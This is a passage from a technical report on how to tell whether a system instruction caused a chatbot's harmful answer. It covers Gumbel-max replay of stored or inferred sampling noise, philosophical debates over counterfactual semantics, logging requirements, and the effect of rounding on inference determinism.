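Uncertainty about both the answer and the person limits how confidently an injury can be attributed to an instruction. Suppose that, given everything known about a case, the answer would have been harmless under the other instruction with probability 0.9, and the person would have escaped injury after a harmless answer with probability 0.6. If the instruction could affect the person only through the answer, the probability that the other instruction would have prevented the injury is between 0.5 and 0.6. The exact value depends on how the two uncertainties are related. Resampling the model might give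 an estimate of the 0.9, but there is no comparable way to estimate the 0.6.

As a partial substitute, Athey and colleagues propose that the service record a second answer that the model could have given, and how probable it was relative to the first. The sampler picks each answer at random, so every session is a tiny experiment on the user. In sessions where only one of the two answers contained a warning, whether the user saw it was random, with recorded odds. After weighting for those odds, the users who saw the warning had, on average, the same intentions as those who didn't, even though nobody recorded their intentions.

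The comparison estimates the combined effect on users' behavior of warnings and whatever else tends to accompany them, such as longer answers. Producing the second answer roughly doubles the cost of a session. The service would also have to learn what its users did afterwards, and serious injuries may be too rare to compare. Even with ample data, the result would be an average over many users, so other evidence would be needed to determine what a particular person would have done after a safer answer.

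## Replaying a language model with the same sampling noise

Resampling usually leaves a range of possible values for the probability of necessity (PN) in any one session, because every run draws fresh noise. Replay can narrow that range. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, the developer can change the instruction and rerun the model with the sampling noise of the original run, so both answers belong to the same session.

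Researchers who study patients also have to estimate the probability of each outcome, and their estimates may be wrong. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid their blood sugar levels and diabetes status, and learned a model from the remaining records. According to that model, about 10 percent of the patients died but would most likely have lived under a computer-learned treatment policy. But the policy was actually worse than that of the simulated doctors. In the case the paper examines, the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Developers who run a language model avoid this kind of error because the network computes the probability of every token. Those probabilities still leave open how the sampler turns noise into tokens.

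### Gumbel-max sampling

The samplers described so far use one random number per token and an interval divided into pieces. Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. For each token t, the sampler draws uₜ uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise, gₜ = −log(−log uₜ). It then picks

the token t with the largest value of log pₜ + gₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the network gave the token. The token with the largest sum is also the one with the smallest value of (−log uₜ)/pₜ, and these values behave like the waiting times of independent alarm clocks. A clock that rings twice as often on average is twice as likely to ring first. A token with a probability of 0.3 therefore wins in 30 percent of draws, exactly as it should.

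In the sleeping-tablet example, the probabilities of "one", "four" and "none" were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under X=1, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 under X=0. The table shows one possible draw of the noise.

| Token | Noise | Sum under X=1 | Sum under X=0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "one" | 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| "four" | 1.5 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| "none" | 0.9 | −1.40 | −0.02 |

Under X=1 the chatbot writes "four". With the same noise under X=0, it would have written "none".

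### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose this sampler because dividing an interval can give strange counterfactuals. In their example, an outcome has four categories with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose we observed category 2. If the pieces of the interval lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the outcome under the other action would have been category 3, even though that action makes category 3 less likely and leaves category 2 as likely as before.

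Oberst and Sontag exclude the odd result with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose we observed outcome i, and the intervention changes the probabilities from p to p′. Then for any other outcome j:

p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ ⟹ the counterfactual outcome is not j

The outcome can switch from i to j only if the ratio of new to old probability is larger for j than for i. In the example, this ratio is 1 for category 2 and about 0.83 for category 3, so the outcome cannot switch from category 2 to category 3.

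Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies the condition. Outcome i was sampled because its sum was larger than j's. The intervention adds log(p′ᵢ/pᵢ) to i's sum and log(p′ⱼ/pⱼ) to j's, while the noise stays the same. If the first addition is at least as large as the second, i's sum is still larger than j's, so j cannot be sampled instead.

Now suppose a single draw decides whether the pharmacy's chatbot gives a harmful answer. The probability of harm is 10 percent under X=1 and 8 percent under X=0, and harm occurred under X=1. Moving to X=0 raises the probability of a harmless answer from 0.90 to 0.92, so by stability every draw that was harmless under X=1 stays harmless. The 8 percent of draws that are harmful under X=0 must therefore all come from the 10 percent that are harmful under X=1. The harm would recur under X=0 with probability 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, so PN is 0.2.

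Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes and two conditions. If the chatbot actually uses Gumbel-max sampling, monotonicity here follows from the code and doesn't have to be assumed.

The calculation depends on harm being a single option. Suppose instead that the chatbot writes the dangerous token "four" with probability 0.10 under X=1, the dangerous token "five" with probability 0.08 under X=0, and "one" otherwise. The harm rates are the same as before, but "four" and "five" have independent noise, so a draw that favoured "four" is little evidence of whether "five" would be chosen. The harm now recurs with a probability of only about 0.15. Counterfactual stability is guaranteed for each token, but not for groups of tokens or whole answers.

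### Storing the noise

Chatzi and colleagues built a version of this sampler that keeps a record of its noise. To find out how an answer would have continued after a change to one of its words, their program works as follows:

1. While the model writes the original answer, save the state of the random number generator before each token.
2. Keep the original text up to the change, and make the change.
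3. For the next token, compute new probabilities from the changed text. Restore the saved state for that step, which reproduces the same Gumbel noise, and pick the token with the largest sum.
4. Repeat step 3 until the model ends its answer.

Saving the states takes far less memory than saving the noise, which has one value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. According to Chatzi and colleagues, each state consists of 16 integers in the software library PyTorch.

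Reusing the original seed is not enough when the change comes partway through an answer. The software would treat the text before the change as part of the prompt, so the first new token would get the noise originally used for the answer's first token. If the change is to the system instruction, the model writes the whole answer again, so the same seed can supply the right noise at every step.

### Inferring the noise afterwards

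If nobody saved the noise, we can still partly infer it from the answer. The simplest method is to draw noise at random and keep only the draws that reproduce the observed outcome. This performs Pearl's abduction step by brute force. In the single-draw example, about 100 of every 1,000 draws would produce harm under X=1, and about 80 of those 100 would also produce it under X=0. With a large vocabulary, the method discards nearly all its draws whenever the observed token was improbable.

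Ravfogel and colleagues use a direct method, hindsight Gumbel sampling. For each token of the original text:

1. Run the original model on the text before the token to get the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Draw the observed token's winning sum from a standard Gumbel distribution. This works because the size of the largest sum is independent of which token achieved it.
3. Draw a sum for every other token from its usual distribution, cut off at the winning sum so that no other token can win.
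4. Subtract each token's log-probability from its sum. What remains is the noise.

The changed model then writes a new text using this noise. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra tokens get fresh noise.

Replaying the model with stored noise gives one counterfactual answer, but with inferred noise the answer can change each time the researcher repeats the procedure. In the single-draw example, a safety team with stored noise would learn whether this customer's harm recurs, while a team that had to infer the noise would learn only that it recurs with probability 0.8.

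Hindsight sampling also assumes that a Gumbel-max sampler generated the original text. If the text came from another sampler, the method still produces noise that fits every token, but that noise wasn't used to generate the text. The method therefore can't show how the software that produced a logged answer would have behaved unless the developer knows which sampler it used.

### The first experiments

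The first tests of both methods date from 2024 and used small models. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a short story about a captain. In its story, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the wording diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the second sentence stayed the same word for word, and the plot changed only after the captain sighted the island. In this version, Maeve gets her wish and is reunited with her lost love.

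Since the noise was the same, the name "Lyra" was a but-for cause of the unhappy ending. But changing "the endless sea" to "the endless blue" also produced a happy ending. Deleting "trusty" changed only the last few words. A single replay can thus identify an irrelevant detail as a but-for cause, so the comparison with harmless rewordings matters here too.

In a larger test, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B answer 2,000 questions from real chatbot users. In each answer they replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, and regenerated everything after it. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old ending into the new one. Replayed endings were closer to the original than resampled ones for both models and across a range of temperatures. This confirms that the shared noise has an effect, but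 not that the counterfactuals are right, because the sampler is designed to favour similarity to the original.

In a third experiment, the models invented census records, and the researchers changed each person's sex or race and replayed the rest of the record. Among 114 people invented by Llama, men and women had the same median income. Yet most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. For some comparisons, the researchers also held intervening attributes, such as occupation, fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex on income. The effects followed a similar pattern but varied less between people. Resampling could also have revealed the average effects, but replay adds a matched counterfactual for each record, which depends on the sampler.

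Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. One technique they used, MEMIT, edits a network's weights to alter a single fact, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Others steer the network's internal activity towards honesty or writing about women, or train the model to follow instructions. For each changed model, they gave the original model the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the sampling noise behind each continuation and replayed it through the changed model. A precise edit should leave sentences about unrelated subjects unchanged.

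None of the techniques did so. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent between the original sentences and their counterfactuals. In one counterfactual for instruction training, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the MEMIT edit moved it to Rome in only 54.6 percent of the counterfactuals and often changed other details. The same design could help a company determine whether the previous version of its model would have given a particular harmful answer.

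### Comparing models with shared noise

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses shared noise to compare models. If two identical models answer the same questions with separate noise, one of them will do better by luck. With the same noise, they give the same answers, so they tie.

Suppose the pharmacy in the single-draw example compares its instructions by running each question once under X=1 and once under X=0. With separate noise, X=0 does better in 9.2 percent of the pairs and worse in 7.2 percent. With shared noise, it does better in 2 percent and never does worse. The difference is 2 percentage points either way, but shared noise removes most of the random variation around it, so the pharmacy would need only about an eighth as many pairs to measure it as precisely.

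The reduction in samples is smaller in practice. Shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach one level of accuracy by 40 percent in a comparison of two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on college computer science questions. The reduction reached 75 percent for more similar models and was almost zero for very different ones. The models also have to share a vocabulary, because the noise is assigned to particular tokens.

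Shared noise can also change a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from six versions of Llama to 500 open-ended questions. The 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with separate noise, but the uncompressed model ranked first alone with shared noise. The researchers suggest that some apparent advantages in existing rankings come from the randomness of generation. But unlike the difference in average scores, how often one model beats another depends on how their answers are paired, so a different way of sharing the noise might produce another ranking.

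*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses the noise to edit students' essays, producing improved versions that stay close to the originals. The method infers noise from an essay as if a language model had written it, then replays that noise with an instruction to aim for a higher or lower score. A setting called β multiplies the noise, and larger values keep the new text closer to the old. On a set of summaries by school students, agreement between the intended score and an automatic grader's score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.33 for the best of three other methods. Much of the difference probably comes from the extra training the model received on graded essays.

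Inferred noise is limited as a tool for attribution here because a student does not write by adding Gumbel noise to a language model's probabilities, so the result is not what the student would have written. The β setting also departs from Pearl's procedure, which leaves the noise unchanged. Multiplying the noise by β has the same effect on token choice as replaying the original noise at temperature β.

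### Other samplers, other counterfactuals

The next table shows what would have happened to "four" under X=0 in the sleeping-tablet example for each sampler. The last row shows the result of resampling.

| Sampler | "four" again | "one" | "none" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval in the order "one", "four", "none" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Interval in the order "four", "one", "none" | 33% | 67% | 0% |
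| Gumbel-max | 33% | 22% | 45% |
| Any sampler with fresh noise | 10% | 50% | 40% |

If "four" is the only harmful answer, Gumbel-max sampling gives the same PN (0.67) as the second sampler but divides the remaining cases differently between "one" and "none". Chatzi and colleagues repeated their edit-distance test with an interval sampler (inverse transform sampling). Replay still kept the text closer to the original than resampling did, but by a smaller margin than with Gumbel-max sampling.

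Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a theorem from the study of human choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose by adding random noise to a fixed score for each option and taking the highest total. If a sampler with more than two options works this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for each option, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. But software can sample in other ways, so the theorem doesn't show that it must use Gumbel-max sampling. The researchers acknowledge this and add that other samplers can also satisfy counterfactual stability.

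Stability is a debatable requirement. Beckers, who also doubts that replay is the right way to interpret such questions, objects that stability biases counterfactuals towards the actual output. This makes it harder to explain an answer by finding a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different one. For a safety team, the same bias would tend to make a harmful answer look as if it would have occurred anyway. The objection is stronger when an analyst picks Gumbel-max sampling for convenience than when the deployed software uses it, because in the second case the bias is a property of the system under investigation.

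### Filters on unlikely tokens

Top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens before the draw, which can break counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler keeps only the two most probable tokens. Under X=1, "one" has probability 0.6, "four" 0.3 and "none" 0.1, so the sampler keeps "one" and "four", and the noise selects "four". Under another instruction, the probabilities are 0.4 for "one", 0.25 for "four" and 0.35 for "none". "One" has lost a larger share of its probability than "four" has, so stability rules out a switch from "four" to "one". But the filter now removes "four" because it is in third place. The sampler then draws from "one" and "none", and with some values of the noise it returns "one".

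Ravfogel and colleagues treat the filter as part of the model, so the stability condition uses the probabilities that remain after filtering. The condition then holds again, because the filter has reduced the probability of "four" to zero. Replay works under either description if it applies the same filter. When Chatzi and colleagues tested both kinds of filter, replayed answers also stayed closer to the originals than resampled ones did.

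### When the words no longer line up

Both methods assign noise by position in the answer, so an extra word shifts every later word onto different noise. Suppose the original answer began "You can take four tablets", with one token per word. Under X=0 the chatbot writes "You can safely take", so the dose comes fifth instead of fourth. The noise that favoured "four" now helps choose "take", and the noise that selected "tablets" now helps choose the dose. That second noise contains almost no information about the original choice of dose, so "four" has roughly its ordinary probability of 0.1 under X=0, rather than the one third it would have had with the words lined up.

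An edit by the researcher doesn't necessarily cause this problem. In Chatzi and colleagues' definition, the edited text replaces everything up to a certain step, whatever its length, and the noise continues from the next step. That is why the story could stay almost the same after "trusty" was deleted. But when the model itself adds or drops a word, neither method realigns the noise, and from then on replay differs little from resampling. If a model writes long reasoning before it answers, the noise can fall out of alignment at many points before the visible answer begins.

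Even when the positions match, the same token can mean different things. In an example from Pona and colleagues, a program playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise from the first scene makes the program more likely to face the lion, even though its first choice was cautious. If the second scene has more options than the first, the original noise has no values for the extra ones, so Pona and colleagues had to fill in zeros for their comparison.

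Abstract counterfactuals, an alternative to replaying token-level noise, carry over the meaning of the original choice. A classifier sorts outputs into categories, such as cautious and reckless. The method then infers noise for the category and favours new outputs that fit it. In a test on 250 short biographies, its developers steered GPT-2 XL towards writing about women. The most probable profession changed in 40 percent of cases with token-level noise and in 4 percent with abstract counterfactuals.

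The 4 percent is unsurprising, because the method conditions on the profession. The method also bypasses the sampler by design, so it can't show what the pharmacy's software would have printed with the same noise. It could help answer a looser question, such as whether a chatbot that had just given reckless advice would also have been reckless under X=0. The answer would depend on both the model and the categories the analyst chose.

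## Whether a random model has one answer it would have given

The samplers compared above produce different answers for what the chatbot would have written under X=0. Beckers concludes that looking for a single answer is a mistake. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its favorite color and it answers "Blue". Beckers argues that we can find out how it would have answered a question about food by asking it that question now. He calls this the simple semantics. Everybody accepts it at temperature 0, because the model has one fixed answer to each prompt. Beckers extends it to models that pick tokens at random. The counterfactual is then a probability distribution over possible answers, which we can estimate by resampling.

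His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers intend a language model to be a random device, in which each token appears with the probability that the network computes.
2. The way the software draws the token is an implementation detail. Replacing the sampler with another that respects the same probabilities leaves the model the same.
3. The actual answer therefore shows only what the actual prompt led to. It carries no information about what a different prompt would have led to.
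4. So counterfactual answers to a different prompt have the same distribution as ordinary answers to it, and resampling already gives that distribution.

### Equations with more than one solution

In Pearl's models, each equation gives exactly one outcome once the noise has a value. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets an equation allow several. He imagines an untreated patient whose condition is certain to be fatal without treatment but who might have recovered with it. A model of Pearl's kind must contain a noise value that settles whether treatment would have worked, even if nobody knows that value. In Beckers's model, the patient might or might not have recovered with treatment, and no further fact settles which. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1973 to theories that require one of the two outcomes to be certain. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic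 causal laws* (2023), which develops a rival theory, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's than its own.

The version with probabilities has a table for each variable, listing the probability of every outcome for every setting of its causes. Beckers updates the table on what happened:

- For the setting of the causes that actually occurred, the actual outcome gets probability 1.
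- For every other setting, the probabilities stay as they were.

Suppose Alice tossed a coin and it landed heads. After this update, it is certain that the coin would have landed heads if she had tossed it, which she did. Beckers criticizes a theory that allows tails here for treating this toss like the next one.

The theorem about language models follows from the update. A network reads the whole text so far, so the prompt is among the causes of every token. If we change the prompt, every token in the new answer has different causes from those in the actual run. The update therefore doesn't change the probabilities of those tokens, and the new answer is exactly as probable as it would be in an ordinary run on that prompt.

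The theorem does not hold for every random system. Suppose that each position in a game depends only on the previous position and move. If a counterfactual game reaches the same position as the actual game at the same turn, and the same move follows, then the next position is certain to be the same as in the actual game.

For a chatbot, the simple semantics lets us compute the probability of necessity (PN) from harm rates alone, which no trial could do earlier in this report. The extra information comes from assuming that the outcomes under the two conditions are independent. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proves that his semantics gives the same PN as Pearl's procedure applied to one particular structural causal model, in which this independence holds. For harm rates of 10 and 8 percent, 0.8 percent of sessions in that model are harmful either way, 9.2 percent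 only with X=1, 7.2 percent only with X=0, and 82.8 percent never. Independence is a coupling, as monotonicity is, and logs cannot confirm either.

Beckers finds the same assumption in other work, including a Russian roulette example by Gelman and Mikhaeil. A person spins and fires either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two outcomes as independent, which is natural when each gun gets its own spin. Replaying a chatbot is more like using one spin for both guns.

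### 0.65 against 0.60

Beckers compares his semantics with Gumbel-max sampling in an example with three possible outcomes, here called A, B and C. The original prompt produced B.

| Outcome | Probability, original prompt | Probability, new prompt | Counterfactual, Gumbel-max | Counterfactual, Beckers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

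A and C were equally probable under the original prompt, and neither occurred. Beckers argues that nothing in this observation favors C, so the shift from 0.60 to 0.65 is a side effect of the Gumbel noise. Counterfactual stability doesn't explain the shift, because his own figures also satisfy stability.

But if the software used Gumbel-max sampling, the observation does favor C. B won, so the noise for A and C can't have been too high. A is less probable than C under the new prompt, so it needs higher noise to win, and ruling out the highest values reduces its chances more. The 0.65 figure is correct for a Gumbel-max program, but it has no basis if the analyst doesn't know the sampler.

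Beckers also proposes a way to favor answers close to the original without choosing a sampler. An analyst lists the outcomes that stability permits and rescales their new probabilities to sum to 1. This can give inconsistent results. Suppose the harm rate is originally 10 percent and is 8 percent under X=0. After a harmful answer, stability permits either outcome, so harm recurs with probability 0.08. After a harmless answer, it permits only another harmless one. Averaged over all sessions, the harm rate under X=0 would be 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8 percent, instead of the true 8 percent. Both Gumbel-max sampling and the simple semantics give the correct average.

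### What 0.2 and 0.92 mean for blame

Suppose again that a single draw decides whether the pharmacy's answer is harmful, with probability 10 percent under X=1 and 8 percent under X=0. If the answer was harmful under X=1, the probability that it would not have been harmful under X=0 is 0.2 with Gumbel-max replay and 0.92 with resampling. The table shows what each method implies for 1,000 sessions that ran under X=1.

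| Had the instruction been X=0 | Gumbel-max replay | Resampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers that become harmless | 20 | 92 |
| Harmful answers that stay harmful | 80 | 8 |
| Harmless answers that become harmful | 0 | 72 |
| Net reduction in harmful answers | 20 | 20 |

A trial can't decide between the two columns, since it only shows that PN is between 0.2 and 1.

The 0.2 reflects ignorance about the noise in this session, and a replay with the stored noise would replace it with 0 or 1. The 0.92 reflects chance, and in Beckers's view no further record could make it more precise, because there is no further fact to discover.

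The 0.92 can mislead someone assigning blame, because it is 1 minus the harm rate under X=0 and doesn't depend on the harm rate under X=1. If X=1 were a safety instruction that had cut the rate from 8 percent to 1 percent, PN for each remaining harmful answer would still be 0.92. On the balance of probabilities, the instruction would count as a but-for cause of harms that it had made less likely. Beckers's own example of 1,000 equally likely outcomes shows the same problem in an extreme form. The change he considers alters none of the probabilities, yet the actual outcome would recur only 1 time in 1,000.

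Most of the 0.92 comes from drawing a new sample, because running the chatbot again under the original instruction would have avoided the harm 90 percent of the time. McNichols and colleagues remove this contribution by reusing the recorded noise, which holds the random part of sampling fixed while the input changes. This is a strong objection to the claim that resampling answers the question about the customer's session.

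A team that accepts the simple semantics could still assign blame by comparing risks. The instruction raised the chance of harm from 8 to 10 percent, so it contributed a fifth of the risk. This is the same 0.2 as before, but here it is a share of the risk the pharmacy imposed, not the probability that the instruction was necessary for the harm. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) also defines actual causation for random systems, so Beckers's approach to causes doesn't rest on PN alone.

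The 0.2 holds only for a Gumbel-max sampler with a single harmful option, and in long answers replay may come close to resampling.

### Whether the sampler is a detail

Beckers defends the claim that samplers are implementation details with the example of a program that uses the time of execution as its seed. Suppose someone ran it on Tuesday. If counterfactuals depend on the seed, the most likely answer to a different prompt would not be the same on Tuesday as on Wednesday, even though the day seems irrelevant. Beckers adds that computer scientists who study programs with random steps usually treat a random draw as a basic operation and ignore how the machine performs it.

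The obvious reply is that the deployed sampler and its seed are facts about the system under investigation. In this program the day affects the answer through the seed, so it isn't strange that changing the day changes the answer. Pearl's procedure changes only the prompt. We reason the same way about accidents. A pedestrian hit by a speeding car might have escaped by leaving home a minute later, but to judge the driver we ask whether a slower car would still have hit the pedestrian if they had left home at the same time.

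Beckers's own criteria support the reply. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, he accepts Pearl's procedure where the noise terms stand for real features of the world and rejects it where they are a mathematical invention that makes the equations deterministic. The number 0.72 in the sleeping-tablet example is real, since the software generated it and could have stored it. Beckers also requires a model to include every cause of its outcomes, so a model of the running software must include the random numbers.

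Beckers does not regard the two accounts as rivals. He says Pearl's suits deterministic systems in which randomness only reflects ignorance. A computer with a pseudorandom generator is such a system, and he agrees that describing it literally would require Pearl's models. He prefers the idealized description because it matches what people mean by a language model, and because outsiders usually can't see the sampler or its seed.

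That preference is reasonable when the question is about the network, because whether the pharmacy should have chosen this model or this instruction shouldn't depend on one evening's random seed. It is harder to justify when the question is what the software would have printed for one customer.

The clock example exposes a practical problem with replay, since a longer prompt might make the software read the clock later and so change the seed. Replaying the old seed would then not show what would have happened, because changing the prompt would also have changed the noise. Without a record of how the timing would have shifted, resampling would give the better estimate.

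Philosophers also disagree about how much of the actual world to hold fixed. *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes, 2024) suggests rewinding the universe to a time when the supposed event still had a reasonable chance of happening, and then using the probability of the outcome given that event. For the pharmacy, this means going back to before the software loaded the instruction. The proposal seems to favor resampling if the software had not yet set its seed at that point, and seems closer to replay if it had.

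In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) let the modeler choose how much the actual and hypothetical worlds share, from nothing to everything possible. They point out that Pearl's models have the greatest possible sharing by definition, since both worlds have the same noise. For most subjects this is a convention, but when a program's noise has been stored, somebody can run the hypothetical case with that same noise.

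### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid raised a more general objection in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000). He argued that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check the assumptions made about them, though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action. He also held that two models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them. Mixes B and C break this rule because they predict the same trial results but different values of PN.

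The objection is strongest against statements that combine outcomes under two incompatible conditions. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains that a person either receives an exposure or does not, so researchers can never sample both outcomes together. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accepts Dawid's point about such pairs but not about each outcome on its own. For the pharmacy, data can test the harm rate under each condition but not the share of sessions that would be harmful under both.

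Dawid and Senn (2023) object in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the idea of both outcomes really existing makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the whole future. Even then, our predictions would have to be probabilistic because our information is limited.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that the two outcomes need not be mysterious. If the noise includes everything that could affect a patient's reaction, before and after treatment, each value of the noise determines a response to each treatment. He also defended using unobservable quantities in a theory, provided the theory answers testable questions. He compared banning them to avoid untestable questions with banning division to avoid dividing by zero.

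Pearl's most specific reply concerns a person who took aspirin, lost a headache and wonders whether the aspirin was responsible. Dawid considered this question important but untestable. Pearl found this contradictory, because an important answer should affect later decisions, and the success of those decisions would test it. He took the question to mean how likely aspirin is to help this person with the next headache, given that it helped with the last one. Researchers could test that by following people through several headaches, if each person's characteristics stay the same throughout.

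The aspirin test works only for causes that persist from one episode to the next, as a person's body chemistry may. A chatbot's sampling noise normally doesn't persist. If the safety team reran the customer's saved context under X=0, 92 percent of the new answers would be harmless, whatever the original noise had been. Pearl's own test would therefore give Beckers's number unless the team also restored the noise.

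Gill and Robins, two statisticians who use counterfactuals to study treatments over time, care less about whether counterfactuals exist in a philosophical sense than about whether existing data already rule out a thought experiment. Dawid has continued to develop an alternative to counterfactuals. His *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021) treats causal inference as a way to help make decisions, which suits the pharmacy's choice of a future instruction better than it suits an inquiry into past harm. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he admits he is annoyed that he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals.

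### How far a replayable program escapes

The central part of Dawid's objection does not apply to a program whose noise is stored. The pharmacy could take 1,000 saved sessions that ran under X=1, replay each under X=0 with the same noise, and record both answers. It would then have both outcomes for each session, which is impossible for a patient. The team could count the pairs to find out whether 20 or 92 of every 100 harmful answers would not have been harmful without the instruction. It could also check the method by replaying sessions under X=1, which should reproduce the logged answers.

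Replay only requires the program to give the same output whenever it has the same input and random numbers. The universe doesn't have to be deterministic, so the numbers could come from an unpredictable physical source, as long as the software recorded them and changing the instruction would not have affected them.

According to Beckers, Dawid himself suggested in 2000 that for counterfactuals in a complete model, outcomes in different worlds should be independent given all the relevant causes, which those worlds share. Beckers presents his semantics as a formal development of this idea. Under Dawid's rule, a patient's outcomes remain random. For the pharmacy's software, the relevant causes include the sampler's random numbers. Given those numbers, each instruction leads to a single answer, so the rule agrees with replay.

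Replaying the program answers Dawid's objection only for what the program computes. The objection still applies to the customer's decision to take the tablets, which nobody can replay. Nor does accepting the replays commit anyone to using "would have" in Pearl's sense. Beckers could accept every replayed pair as a fact about the software and still hold that the question people mean to ask about the model has only a probability as its answer.

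## What must be logged for a replay

A developer can replay a session only if somebody stored its noise, and an ordinary chat log contains none of it. The table below ranks five kinds of record, each adding to those above it.

| Record | Question it can answer | Can someone without the weights answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and answer | Association: how often harm accompanies a phrase or an instruction | Yes, by counting |
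| Full context and exact model version | Effect of a change: how often this context would lead to harm under another instruction | Yes, while the provider still offers that version |
| Decoding settings and token probabilities | Distribution over counterfactual answers, given the type of sampler | Rarely, because providers return few probabilities or none |
| Seed and sampler code | This session's counterfactual answer, unless rounding changes a token | Only if the provider accepts the old seed |
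| Numerically reproducible serving | Exact replay | Only if the provider reruns the session |

The weights of an open model are public, so these limits on outsiders apply only to closed models, such as the one the pharmacy rents.

The context in the second row has to include memory, retrieved documents and hidden instructions, because anything missing could be a hidden common cause. The log also has to include the decoding settings, because a team that resampled at the wrong temperature would get the wrong harm rate. In the sleeping-tablet example, "four" has a probability of 0.3 at temperature 1 but about 0.2 at temperature 0.5.

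With the third row, the team can work out which noise values could have produced the answer, but can't tell which of them actually occurred. To do this, the team needs the probability of every token under both the original and the changed context. A developer can recompute these probabilities from the weights, while an outsider depends on what the provider returns. A few probabilities may be enough if the outcome depends on a single token, such as "four" in the sleeping-tablet example.

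The seed and the sampler code narrow this distribution to one answer only if the network computes the same probabilities again. It often doesn't, even with the same weights on the same machine.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature 0, the sampler's random numbers play no part. In 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested whether the same input then always gives the same output. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, and received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

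The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms at every step.

The order of addition changes because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer one customer receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. One large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU, gives the same result every time.

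In a causal model of the chatbot, other users' traffic is thus part of the noise. It is unlikely to be a hidden common cause, since there is little reason to expect rounding to favour harmful answers at busy times. But Pearl's procedure holds all the noise fixed while the instruction changes. To do that literally, the provider would have to store and rerun all the other customers' requests in the batch. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the other requests in the batch can also influence which part processes a token.

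How often rounding changes an answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested four open models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature 0, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90 percent of the answers differed between setups in the common 16-bit format, BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in the more precise 32-bit format. On a competition test with only 30 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups.

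These differences begin where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of the study's examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run the figures were 46.64 and 46.65 percent, so the model wrote "have". Near ties are common in reasoning models, and their outputs are long, so rounding has many chances to change a token.

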